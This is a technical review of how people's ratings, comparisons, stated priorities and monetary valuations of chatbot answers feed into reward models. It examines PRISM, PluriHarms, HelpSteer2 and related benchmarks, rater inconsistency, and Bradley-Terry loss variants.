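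The missing correlations would also help to detect a halo effect like the one E. L. Thorndike suspected in ratings of teachers. Ratings alone aren't enough to detect one. In *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (2022), a dataset of rated photographs, most attributes correlate at around .5. This could be because people rated everything about a photograph they liked highly, or because photographs with good light also tend to have good composition. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a review of research on ratings, argues that studies had not managed to separate these two sources of correlation, and recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes.

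In PPaint, researchers could further separate raters' values from the answer format by varying the expert as well as the format. Here are some invented correlations between coloration and composition.

| Who judged the two dimensions | Same format | Different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Same expert | .70 | .55 |
| Different experts | .45 | .40 |

If all the measures are equally reliable, the .40 reflects what the paintings have in common or an impression that the whole panel shares. The step from .40 to .45 is a format effect common to different experts. The step from .40 to .55 is one expert's general impression, which carries over from ratings to comparisons. The remaining .10 is particular to one expert using one format, as when someone gives a painting 4s on every dimension. It is best to leave overall quality out of this analysis, because it ought to correlate with the other dimensions.

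An older study suggests that the expert's own impression could have a large effect on ratings. Campbell and Fiske discuss Chi's 1937 research on halo effects, treating each rater as a method. Ratings of the same trait by different raters generally did not correlate more highly than ratings of different traits by the same rater.

Even with all the correlations, an analysis of PPaint could detect only fairly large effects. A correlation of .50 across 50 paintings has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .26 to .68, so an analysis of a single pair of dimensions could not distinguish a correlation of .45 from one of .40. Averaging over categories and pairs of dimensions would help, but the 45,900 comparisons come from 15 people, with only five judging any one painting. For a factor model, two formats also wouldn't be enough to determine the trait weights, as the survey experiments showed.

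## Stated priorities and ratings in the PRISM dataset

A developer who wants to know what people value in chatbot answers can ask them directly or infer it from their ratings. Researchers can compare the two methods using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants used sliders to show how strongly they agreed that it was important for an AI model to be, for example, factual and informative.

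Each participant then held about six conversations, some on any topic, some about their values and some about a controversial issue. Up to four language models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the model whose answer scored highest. Afterwards, participants rated that answer on several attributes, such as how well-written it was, and indicated how much each attribute had mattered in their choice.

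PRISM participants saw the competing answers side by side, so their ratings already involved a comparison, as in Hsee's joint condition. They never made a separate choice, because the software treated the highest-rated answer as the choice and broke ties at random. PRISM therefore can't show whether people choose differently from how they rate, but it can show whether they give higher ratings to answers with the attributes they call important.

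### Three ways to measure an attribute

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 first-turn answers rated by 1,396 participants. They compared answers to the same message, which removes differences in how generously people rate. The table shows how much a rating changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation while the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen stay the same.

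| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | 0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey covered seven attributes that participants also rated after each conversation, but not length, lists or refusals. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 in importance and factuality 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54. Because most people considered nearly all the attributes important, Chen and colleagues used relative priorities, which are ipsative like the adjusted ratings of parents' values.

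The researchers then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how the attribute was measured.

| Measure of the attribute | Example for factuality | Average match | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Twelve text features combined | Features weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
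| Other people's perceptions | Other participants' average factuality rating for the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The match is the change in an attribute's weight, in rating points, when a person's priority for it is one standard deviation higher. The three estimates come from a single model, and separate models give similar values. The estimate for the combined text features falls between the other two, but the data don't clearly distinguish it from either.

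The zero in the top row is weak evidence about whether people know what they want, because most of the text features were poor measures of qualities such as factuality. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to perceived factuality (.01), and a person who cares about accuracy has no reason to prefer responses with more capitalised words. Length was somewhat more closely related to perceived factuality (.09).

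Models that seemed factual also seemed helpful and well-written; the average correlation between the seven attributes across the 21 models was .92. To check whether the match with other people's perceptions reflected only overall quality, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute. The match fell from 0.93, the estimate when perceptions are the only measure in the model, to −0.06. This test resembles Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, that agreement about one trait should exceed the correlations between different traits.

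However, 0.85 points is a small effect on a 100-point scale, and much smaller than the weight on length. The match was also weakest for the attribute most relevant to this report, whether an answer reflects the participant's own values (0.17, with a standard error of 0.29). That is unsurprising, because an answer that reflects other people's values may conflict with the participant's. Other people's perceptions are a better measure of attributes that most people agree on, such as good writing.

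### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Using text-matching rules, Chen and colleagues found requests for shorter answers from 7 percent of participants and for longer ones from 24 percent. The rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so both figures are probably too low.

People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This relation also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Raters' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict the weight they gave to length. Specific comments were therefore more informative about that weight than sliders about general qualities.

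But people who asked for shorter answers didn't usually prefer them. For each standard deviation increase in such requests, the weight on length fell by only 0.78 points, from an average of 5.56. By these estimates, even someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations would be roughly indifferent to length. The models had instructions to write no more than 50 words, so many of the "long" answers in PRISM were still short. People might react differently to answers of several pages.

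### Why the match is weak

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a weak match between priorities and ratings, which can all be true at once.

The first is that people may not know what drives their judgments. The reasons they gave for choosing an answer were only weakly related to its measurable features, but closely related to how they rated it on the same attribute (standardised coefficient .55). However, people reported both at the same time, about the same answer and on similar sliders, so some of that relation may come from the shared format. A person may also be right that she chose an answer because it seemed informative, without realising that its length made it seem so.

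Poor measures of the attributes are a better-supported explanation, because the text features matched people's perceptions badly. A single slider for factuality also can't distinguish between the different things people mean by "truthful". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included.

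Averaging may also explain part of the pattern. Other people's perceptions are averaged over many ratings, which removes much of the random error. When the raters were split into two halves, the halves' perceptions correlated at .35 to .83, whereas the combined text features predicted individual perceptions only weakly, at .01 to .12. The better match could therefore come from greater reliability as well as from measuring the right thing.

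Finally, what people want depends on the conversation. Length affected ratings more when the participant's message was long or the topic was controversial, and refusals lowered ratings less on controversial topics. Participants stated their priorities once, for AI models in general, so one number covered all of these situations.

The results are evidence against the view that stated priorities are meaningless, but they can't show how much people know about their own judgments. To measure that, researchers would need to vary accuracy and length separately, ask people beforehand how much each matters to them, and collect enough ratings to estimate the weight each person gives to accuracy and length.

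### Differences that are real but hard to use

PRISM contains too few ratings per person to estimate each person's weights reliably. People differed in how they weighted length. On a common scale, the average weight was .23 and the standard deviation between people was .17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers to the same message. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only .02 on average across the features. Simulations showed that correlations would be this low even if people really differ this much, because the median participant had only six conversations.

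Personal information therefore did little to help predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike predicted 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, from written comments and, with more uncertainty, from a person's past liking for particular models. Stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and adding demographics made predictions worse. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points.

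So a developer with six conversations per user would gain more by improving the shared model than by adding a personal profile. A longer history might reveal differences between users that six conversations can't, so the comparison doesn't show that people want nearly the same things.

### The same people two years later

In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited PRISM participants to return for a new study, *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 took part. Each person talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary small Llama model, and another had personal information in its instructions. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings and a fourth on the same ratings with a component for each person.

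On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model with general training 4.33 points higher than the ordinary one. Personalised training added another 1.46 points, but when people ranked the models, the difference between the two kinds of training was too small to detect. As in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from what people had in common.

Part of the two trained models' advantage came from writing longer answers than the others, and it shrank when the researchers adjusted for length. In the opening turn, where people chose one of four answers without rating them, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. People therefore preferred longer answers even without a rating slider.

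The follow-up also includes both ratings and rankings of the same conversations by the same people, which the original dataset lacks. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, averaged .57. If there were no ties, that would mean the ratings and rankings put 78.5 percent of pairs in the same order.

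This is poor agreement for judgments made in the same session, but nobody rated or ranked the same conversations twice, so random error could account for all of the disagreement. Ratings agreed more often with the prices people said they would pay for each model (72.3 percent of the time) than with their rankings. This hints at an effect of the answer format, since ratings and prices both require a number for each model, while a ranking requires an order. However, the gap is small and the prices were hypothetical.

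When participants saw the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests that stated preferences are quite stable, but the question used an agree-disagree format, which can encourage people to accept whatever they read. Almost half edited their instructions when they had the chance, though usually only a little.

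### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to ask whether the ratings reflect preferences at all. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 of those pairs (20 percent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

Only 65 of the 136 pairs behind this figure had identical answers, so different scores may have been justified for the other 71. An appendix reports a rate of 55 percent for a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, but that set probably includes different answers to the same message, which people ought to score differently. According to the paper, the median annotator was also inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, which fits the larger set better.

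Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 pairs in which the message, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Their classification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 32% |
| Mistake or confusion about the task | 4 | 9% |
| Real but unsettled attitude | 1 | 2% |

The second category is the kind of constructed preference that psychologists found with gambles. The 57 percent is a share of only those cases selected for being inconsistent, so we can't use it to estimate how often PRISM ratings in general don't reflect an underlying attitude.

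The researchers also classified the cases themselves, largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under "no real attitude". The close relation between content and category therefore follows largely from how they assigned the categories, though they take it as support for their scheme. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

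Some of these cases may also arise because people see the answers side by side. A person might score a polite greeting low next to a much warmer one and high next to a garbled one while applying the same criteria both times, even though the slider is meant to rate each answer separately. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answer several times with the same competing answers and several times with different ones.

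### Harm ratings and inconsistent raters

The second dataset in the analysis, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful people consider various requests to an AI. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that its annotators were based in the United States and judged the requests, not an AI's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for their wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. This difference looks like a real effect of wording, unless people thought the requests differed in substance.

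For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) because people differed in which question they rated higher. People may have reacted differently to the wording, or the differences may be random error. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

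The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests. It also reports that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. If consistent annotators have more genuine preferences, developers who include all annotators may be underestimating how harmful people think these requests are.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by grouping the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much random sets of her ratings varied. "Inconsistent" therefore doesn't mean that she contradicted herself. Suppose one person rates every request about self-harm 95, while another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second person may count as less consistent simply because she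 distinguishes between the requests.

The measure could also produce some of the 13-point difference. People who rate nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 give high harm ratings and also look consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary within that theme.

Another result weakens the case for filtering. In simulations with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict for 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The analysis does not show that the more consistent half's verdicts are closer to what people value, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

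A fairer test would have raters judge some requests twice to identify the unreliable ones, then check whether removing those raters brings the labels closer to an outside standard. It should also compare the result with that of removing the same number of raters at random.

### Correcting for how each person uses the scale

Instead of removing raters, a developer can try to correct their scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's judgments and gives each rater a straight line:

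rating by person j = αⱼ × reward model score + βⱼ + error

The offset βⱼ is higher for a lenient rater, and the slope αⱼ is larger for someone who spreads her scores widely. With few ratings per person, these estimates are noisy, so the method pulls them towards the average of all raters, a technique called shrinkage. For the slope, this gives

corrected αⱼ = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

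where ω = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ). Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes between people and Vⱼ is the variance of the random error in one person's estimate. Suppose τ² is .04 and Vⱼ is .12, so ω is .25. If a person's own estimate is 1.8 and the average is 1.0, the corrected slope is 1.2. With more ratings, Vⱼ falls and her own estimate counts for more.

With the correction, the typical error in predicting a PRISM rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 percent. On PluriHarms it fell by 9.7 percent. The model put the same share of PRISM pairs in the right order, .6834, with and without the correction. Raj proves that this share can't change whenever the slopes are positive. As the first section showed, leniency and a wide spread of scores don't change the order in which one rater puts the answers.

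This helps explain why, in Chen and colleagues' analysis, weights estimated for each person also improved predictions of how high she would rate answers but not of which answer she would prefer. The correction can still matter in training, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the difference between two scores, and a steeper slope makes the same preference look stronger.

Rasch models can also change the order of items when different people judged them. In the hate-speech data analysed in *Rating the Raters*, 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. For each question, the model predicts the odds of one answer category against the next lower one:

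log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The terms are the comment's hatefulness θ, the question's difficulty δ, the rater's severity α and the threshold τₖ for moving up to category k (a different τ from the one in shrinkage). Each additional unit of severity divides a rater's odds of moving up a category by 2.7. If a severe rater judged comment A and a lenient one judged comment B, the model can rank A as more hateful even though B got the higher rating. Estimating severity requires comments that many people have judged. This scale was based on 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each.

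The thresholds also reveal problems that measures of agreement miss. AI raters agreed well on whether comments called for violence (alpha = .758), but their thresholds for that question were out of order, so the answer categories did not work as steps on a single scale.

The first section described AI raters whose severity varied between questions. Severity can also vary between comments, as when a rater is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another. Statistics that measure how well the model fits can reveal this, but researchers have to decide whether the variation is a bias or a value.

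Neither correction can distinguish a rater who uses the slider generously from one who likes the answers more, a problem that also came up with parents' ratings. Neither can correct a format effect that all raters share, such as the extra point for long answers imagined in the first section. No rater would look unusual, so the extra point would stay in the reward model's score or in the estimated quality of the answers.

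## HelpSteer2: ratings and comparisons in one reward model

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5. Researchers at NVIDIA later collected both kinds of judgment from people and used them to train a single reward model.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 American annotators rate chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, with two responses to each. At least three people rated each response.

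Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then published comparisons of the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The annotators had made each comparison right after rating both responses. They marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3, and wrote a short justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

So the same people used both formats, as the experts did with paintings. But those experts had two days' rest in between, whereas these annotators could easily remember their ratings and choose accordingly. The ratings were also partly comparisons already, because the researchers had annotators rate the two responses one after the other so that the scores would reflect the difference between them.

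Wang and colleagues gave annotators separate criteria for the comparisons. Instruction following came first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity. Annotators were to use "slightly better" only when the responses did not differ on the first two. If everything else was equal, they were to choose the shorter response. This tie-breaker only makes sense when comparing responses, so it gives brevity a weight in the comparisons that it may not have in the ratings.

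### What the filters did

Three to five people compared most pairs. The researchers kept their three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the average to a whole number. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where those three answers differed by more than two steps, then the 22 percent of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from .489 to .878.

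A filter like this produces high agreement almost by itself. If three people each picked one of the six labels at random, a quarter of pairs would pass the filter, and agreement on those would be .77 or .86, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one or two. The real annotators were clearly not guessing, since about 70 percent of pairs passed, but .489 is a better measure of how much they agreed. Similar filters on the ratings removed about half of all annotations.

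The discarded disagreement was probably part random error and part differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models that give each response a single score treat pairs that divide annotators much like pairs on which annotators agree. Models that predict a spread of scores could identify divisive responses, but training them requires the disagreements that filtering removes.

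### How often the two formats agree

Combining the percentages that Wang and colleagues report gives roughly this table, in percent of all pairs before they removed those without a winner.

| | Comparison: a winner | Comparison: no winner |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings: a winner | 66 | 7 |
| Helpfulness ratings: a tie | 12 | 15 |

On about a fifth of pairs, annotators favored one response in one format but judged the two equal in the other, compared with 45 percent in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The strength of preference correlated .90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. If both were normally distributed, that correlation would imply opposite winners on only 1 or 2 percent of pairs, compared with 14.2 percent in the earlier study. Having the same people judge in both formats probably explains much of the improvement, but the filters and the annotators' memory of their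 ratings may too. Nobody judged a pair twice in the same format, so there is no baseline for random error.

When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the comparisons still had a winner 45.5 percent of the time. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that comparisons capture differences too fine for the rating scale, because annotators tossing coins between the two "slightly better" labels would produce a winner almost as often. Three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time, and with five, the filter would always find three matching answers. At the ratings' average of 3.4 annotators, coin tosses would produce a winner in about 40 percent of such pairs.

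The second response did better in both formats, by about five percentage points. It may have come from a stronger chatbot more often, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Comparing the two formats cannot reveal such a bias if it affects both.

### Three ways to train on comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One kind, the regression model, learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. The others learned from the comparisons with versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. If Δ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and m is the strength of preference from 1 to 3, the losses are

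regular: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

Meta's Llama 2 team used the margin version. If the chosen response scores one point higher but annotators called it much better, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with .31 in the regular version, even though the model ranks the two responses correctly. The scaled version gives a loss of .94, as if each "much better" pair appeared three times in the data. Its penalties are largest when the model gets a strong preference backwards.

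This weighting can reverse what a model learns. Suppose informal answers win two comparisons narrowly and lose a third by "much better", and nothing else distinguishes the answers. The regular loss gives informal answers a 67 percent chance of winning. The scaled loss gives them 40 percent, because it gives the one defeat more weight than the two wins combined.

The researchers evaluated the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A model gets a prompt right if it scores the preferred response higher.

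| Training | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, about the same as the best model trained on comparisons alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little if the training uses all the information in it, including the strength of preference. The two kinds of data were matched in prompts and responses but not in amount. The regression model was trained on about 10,100 pairs of rated responses, and the Bradley-Terry models on 6,766 pairs.

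The best result came from training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. Multiplying the second stage's changes to the model's weights by 1.52 raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2, perhaps because Bradley-Terry scores can run from about −35 to 5 and the regression then has to compress them into a range from 0 to 4.

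To test whether the comparisons added anything, the researchers repeated the second stage with the ratings converted into pairs. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the comparisons seem to contain something that the ratings lack. They may capture a different view of the responses, or they may be a second measurement that averages out some of the random error in the first. A second round of ratings would have distinguished these explanations.

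These differences are small. With 2,985 tasks, sampling error is about half a point, and the researchers reported whichever saved version of each model did best on RewardBench itself. Removing training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the score of 93.7 to 93.3.

### What RewardBench could not detect

The reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 scores in October 2024. But RewardBench consists of preferred and rejected pairs, so this score cannot show that combining ratings and comparisons removed the effects of the answer format.

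Suppose a reward model gives long answers an undeserved half point, and the preferred response in every benchmark task is better by two points. The model gets every task right with or without the bonus. But if a developer uses it to pick the best of 16 answers that differ in quality by a tenth of a point, length will often determine the winner. If the people who labelled the benchmark also favoured length, the bonus could raise the model's benchmark score.

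The benchmark's labels also reflect who made them. On the difficult chat questions, NVIDIA's best model scored within about two points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B when people had chosen the better response, but 11 to 19 points below it when GPT-4 had chosen. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

A later benchmark, RM-Bench, comes closer to testing for unwanted effects of style by pairing correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varying their length and formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench got 92.2 percent right when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, but only 48.0 percent when the wrong one did, slightly worse than guessing. The model was trained on both ratings and comparisons, so this result doesn't show which of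 them, if either, taught it to favour elaborate answers.

By then the same group considered RewardBench "no longer relevant", because the top models scored above 95 percent and some tasks contained clues to the right answer, such as correct solutions marking the final answer differently. Their new dataset has 40,476 pairs, each with a comparison, its strength and a justification, but no ratings. They kept the scaled loss. Their best conventional reward model scored 82.4 overall on RM-Bench and 80.0 when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

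*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the original benchmark harder by asking models to find one correct response among four. Scores fell by about 20 points. One set of questions has several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on this set only if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. These questions could detect a harmful effect of forced choices, which make annotators choose "red" over "green" even when they don't care.

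Scores on this benchmark correlated .87 with how well 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers, but they predicted training results much less well. Among reward models built on the same base as the chatbot being trained, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, while some high-scoring ones built on another base hardly helped. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow individual tastes. Its scores had a rank correlation of only .37 with results after training, though two older benchmarks did worse.

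### Graded labels as probabilities

Comparison strengths can also serve as probabilities. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each label a value z between 0 and 1, such as .5 for a tie and .75 for "slightly better", and minimise

−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is now the first response's score minus the second's. With z = .75, the loss is lowest when Δ is about 1.1, so a slight preference calls for a small lead. In the scaled loss, a slight preference still pulls the scores apart without limit, only with less force.

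Finer labels help because they contain less random variation. If 80 percent of people prefer the first response, labels of 0 and 1 average .8 with a variance of .16. If people may also answer .5, and 40 percent do so while the rest answer 1, the average is still .8 but the variance falls to .06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind reduce a model's capacity to fit noise in its training data.

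The proof assumes that there are no format effects, meaning that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response, whatever scale they use. The experiments satisfy this assumption by construction, because a reward model generated the labels. With the smaller of two language models, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7 percent with two levels to 80.2 with three and 81.0 with five. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

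Human labels may not work this way. Nearly everyone would prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake but call it only slightly better. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would agree. But this asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and they may use different criteria to do so.

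### When the order is not enough

The spelling mistake also shows why a developer might want to know how much better a response is. Suppose chatbot A corrects a dangerous medical error that B makes, and B words two other answers slightly better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) assigns a gain of 100 to the correction and 0.2 to each improvement in wording. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A's total gain is 99.6 higher.

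A second developer might value the correction at only .3. She should then choose B, by a margin of .1. Both developers would give the same answers to all three comparisons, so no training method that uses only these answers can pick the right chatbot for both. Whitfill and Slocum prove this in general for data that record only which response is better.

Bradley-Terry models infer how much better one answer is from how consistently people choose it in comparisons. People would choose the corrected spelling and the corrected medical advice almost every time, so the two gains would look equally large.

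Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these amounts and trained chatbots so that the differences in score between responses matched them. They compared this method with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

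In the most direct test, two chatbots differed on three prompts, and labelers judged which chatbot was better overall. Training on amounts matched their judgment in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on choices. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

A second experiment found a 50 percent higher average reward, but a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. The third used amounts given by people and ordinary training, and the two methods matched people's choices about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent). The amounts helped more on pairs where people would pay a lot. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent (about 19 wins to 30), which could be chance.

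### Strength and money are formats too

The theorem about comparisons holds regardless of how people answer questions about money. But the proposed remedy works only if the amounts people state measure the gains, and in the experiments with gambles, people weighted attributes differently when they named prices than when they chose.

Whitfill and Slocum's form combines the two tasks. Labelers first put the better response on top and then enter an amount, so the direction of the preference comes from a choice and its size from a price. A labeler who would choose one response but put a higher price on the other would have no way to report the conflict.

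The labelers didn't actually pay anything, either. Some stated their values in money and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset mixes the two. Five people labeled the data, one per training pair, and they agreed with each other about 67 percent of the time on a small separate set. The researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. As with parents' ratings, this removes the effect of a habit of naming large numbers, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

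They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices, so the amounts are not pure noise. But as with Bansal and colleagues' reward models, testing a model in the format it was trained on can't reveal a format effect that it has learned.

Strength labels are just as hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators hired through the company Scale AI mostly answered "better", while those hired through another company, Translated, more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained people differently or that Translated's prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation is enough. Scale AI's annotators had also judged HelpSteer2, whose prompts came mostly from the same older collection, and their answers clustered around no preference.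 Yet on programming prompts from that collection, they favoured the stronger labels. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss passes the difference on to the reward model, so a group that answers "better" where another answers "slightly better" gets twice the influence.

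## Pooling several kinds of feedback with a term for each format

NVIDIA trained its best reward model on ratings first and then on comparisons, and the reverse order worked less well. A developer can avoid choosing an order by training on all the judgments at once, using a model of how each kind of judgment depends on what the rater wants.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed such a model for robots. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice between options, where each option stands for something the robot could do. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on display. When someone switches a robot off, the options are stopping and carrying on, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. The probability that a person picks option c is

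P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r is the reward, a score for each behaviour, and the sum covers all the options. If β is 0, people choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always pick the option with the highest reward. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of all the judgments, with a separate β for each kind. This is correct only if the judgments are independent once the reward is known. If the HelpSteer2 annotators chose whichever response they had just rated higher, the formula would count one opinion twice.

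The model can include some format effects. People tend to reward or punish a robot based on how well it did relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. But r is the same in every format, so the model has no term for the difference if a rater gives length more weight when she rates answers than when she compares them.

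### What a scale parameter can correct

In this formula, the scale parameter β indicates how consistently the choices in one feedback channel follow the underlying scores. Many researchers set it to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether estimating β separately for each kind leads to better rewards.

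They used small grid worlds in which a robot moves between coloured cells and the reward depends on the colours. To estimate β, they assigned a person a known reward, collected feedback based on it, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer other rewards from new feedback. With simulated people who made many mistakes, the estimated β worked much better than setting β to 1, and about as well as the true value.

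Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose behaviour A's reward is one point higher than B's, but a person picks B by mistake. If β is 1, the model gives this mistake a probability of 27 percent. If β is 5, the probability is less than 1 percent, so training will raise B's reward relative to A's to explain the choice.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. They made behaviours hard to demonstrate, by having the robot slip, and easy to compare. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people rarely chose badly.

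A scale parameter is less useful against systematic errors. In further simulations, simulated people ignored the distant future, paid attention only to extreme moments, or were too optimistic about what would happen. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, and the results were often far worse than those from a model that was given the correct bias. This is unsurprising because β multiplies the whole reward, so it can make all the weights larger or smaller but can't change the weight of length relative to accuracy.

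### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated rater

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of computer-generated feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving.

| Kind of feedback | How the simulation produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Total reward of a stretch of behaviour, sorted into ten levels |
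| Comparison | The stretch with the higher total reward wins; near ties are left out |
| Demonstration | Behaviour of an expert program trained on the true reward |
| Correction | The expert's better version of a given stretch |
| Description | Average reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
| Comparison of descriptions | The group with the higher average reward wins |

Each dataset contained 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, except the dataset of descriptions, which contained 10,000 groups. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used its scores to train a program that controlled the robot or car.

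The formula for choices does not work well for ratings. In Metz and colleagues' version, every possible rating of a behaviour stands for that same behaviour, so the formula would make all ten ratings equally likely. In practice, they trained on ratings and descriptions with squared error, and on the other four kinds of feedback with the Bradley-Terry loss.

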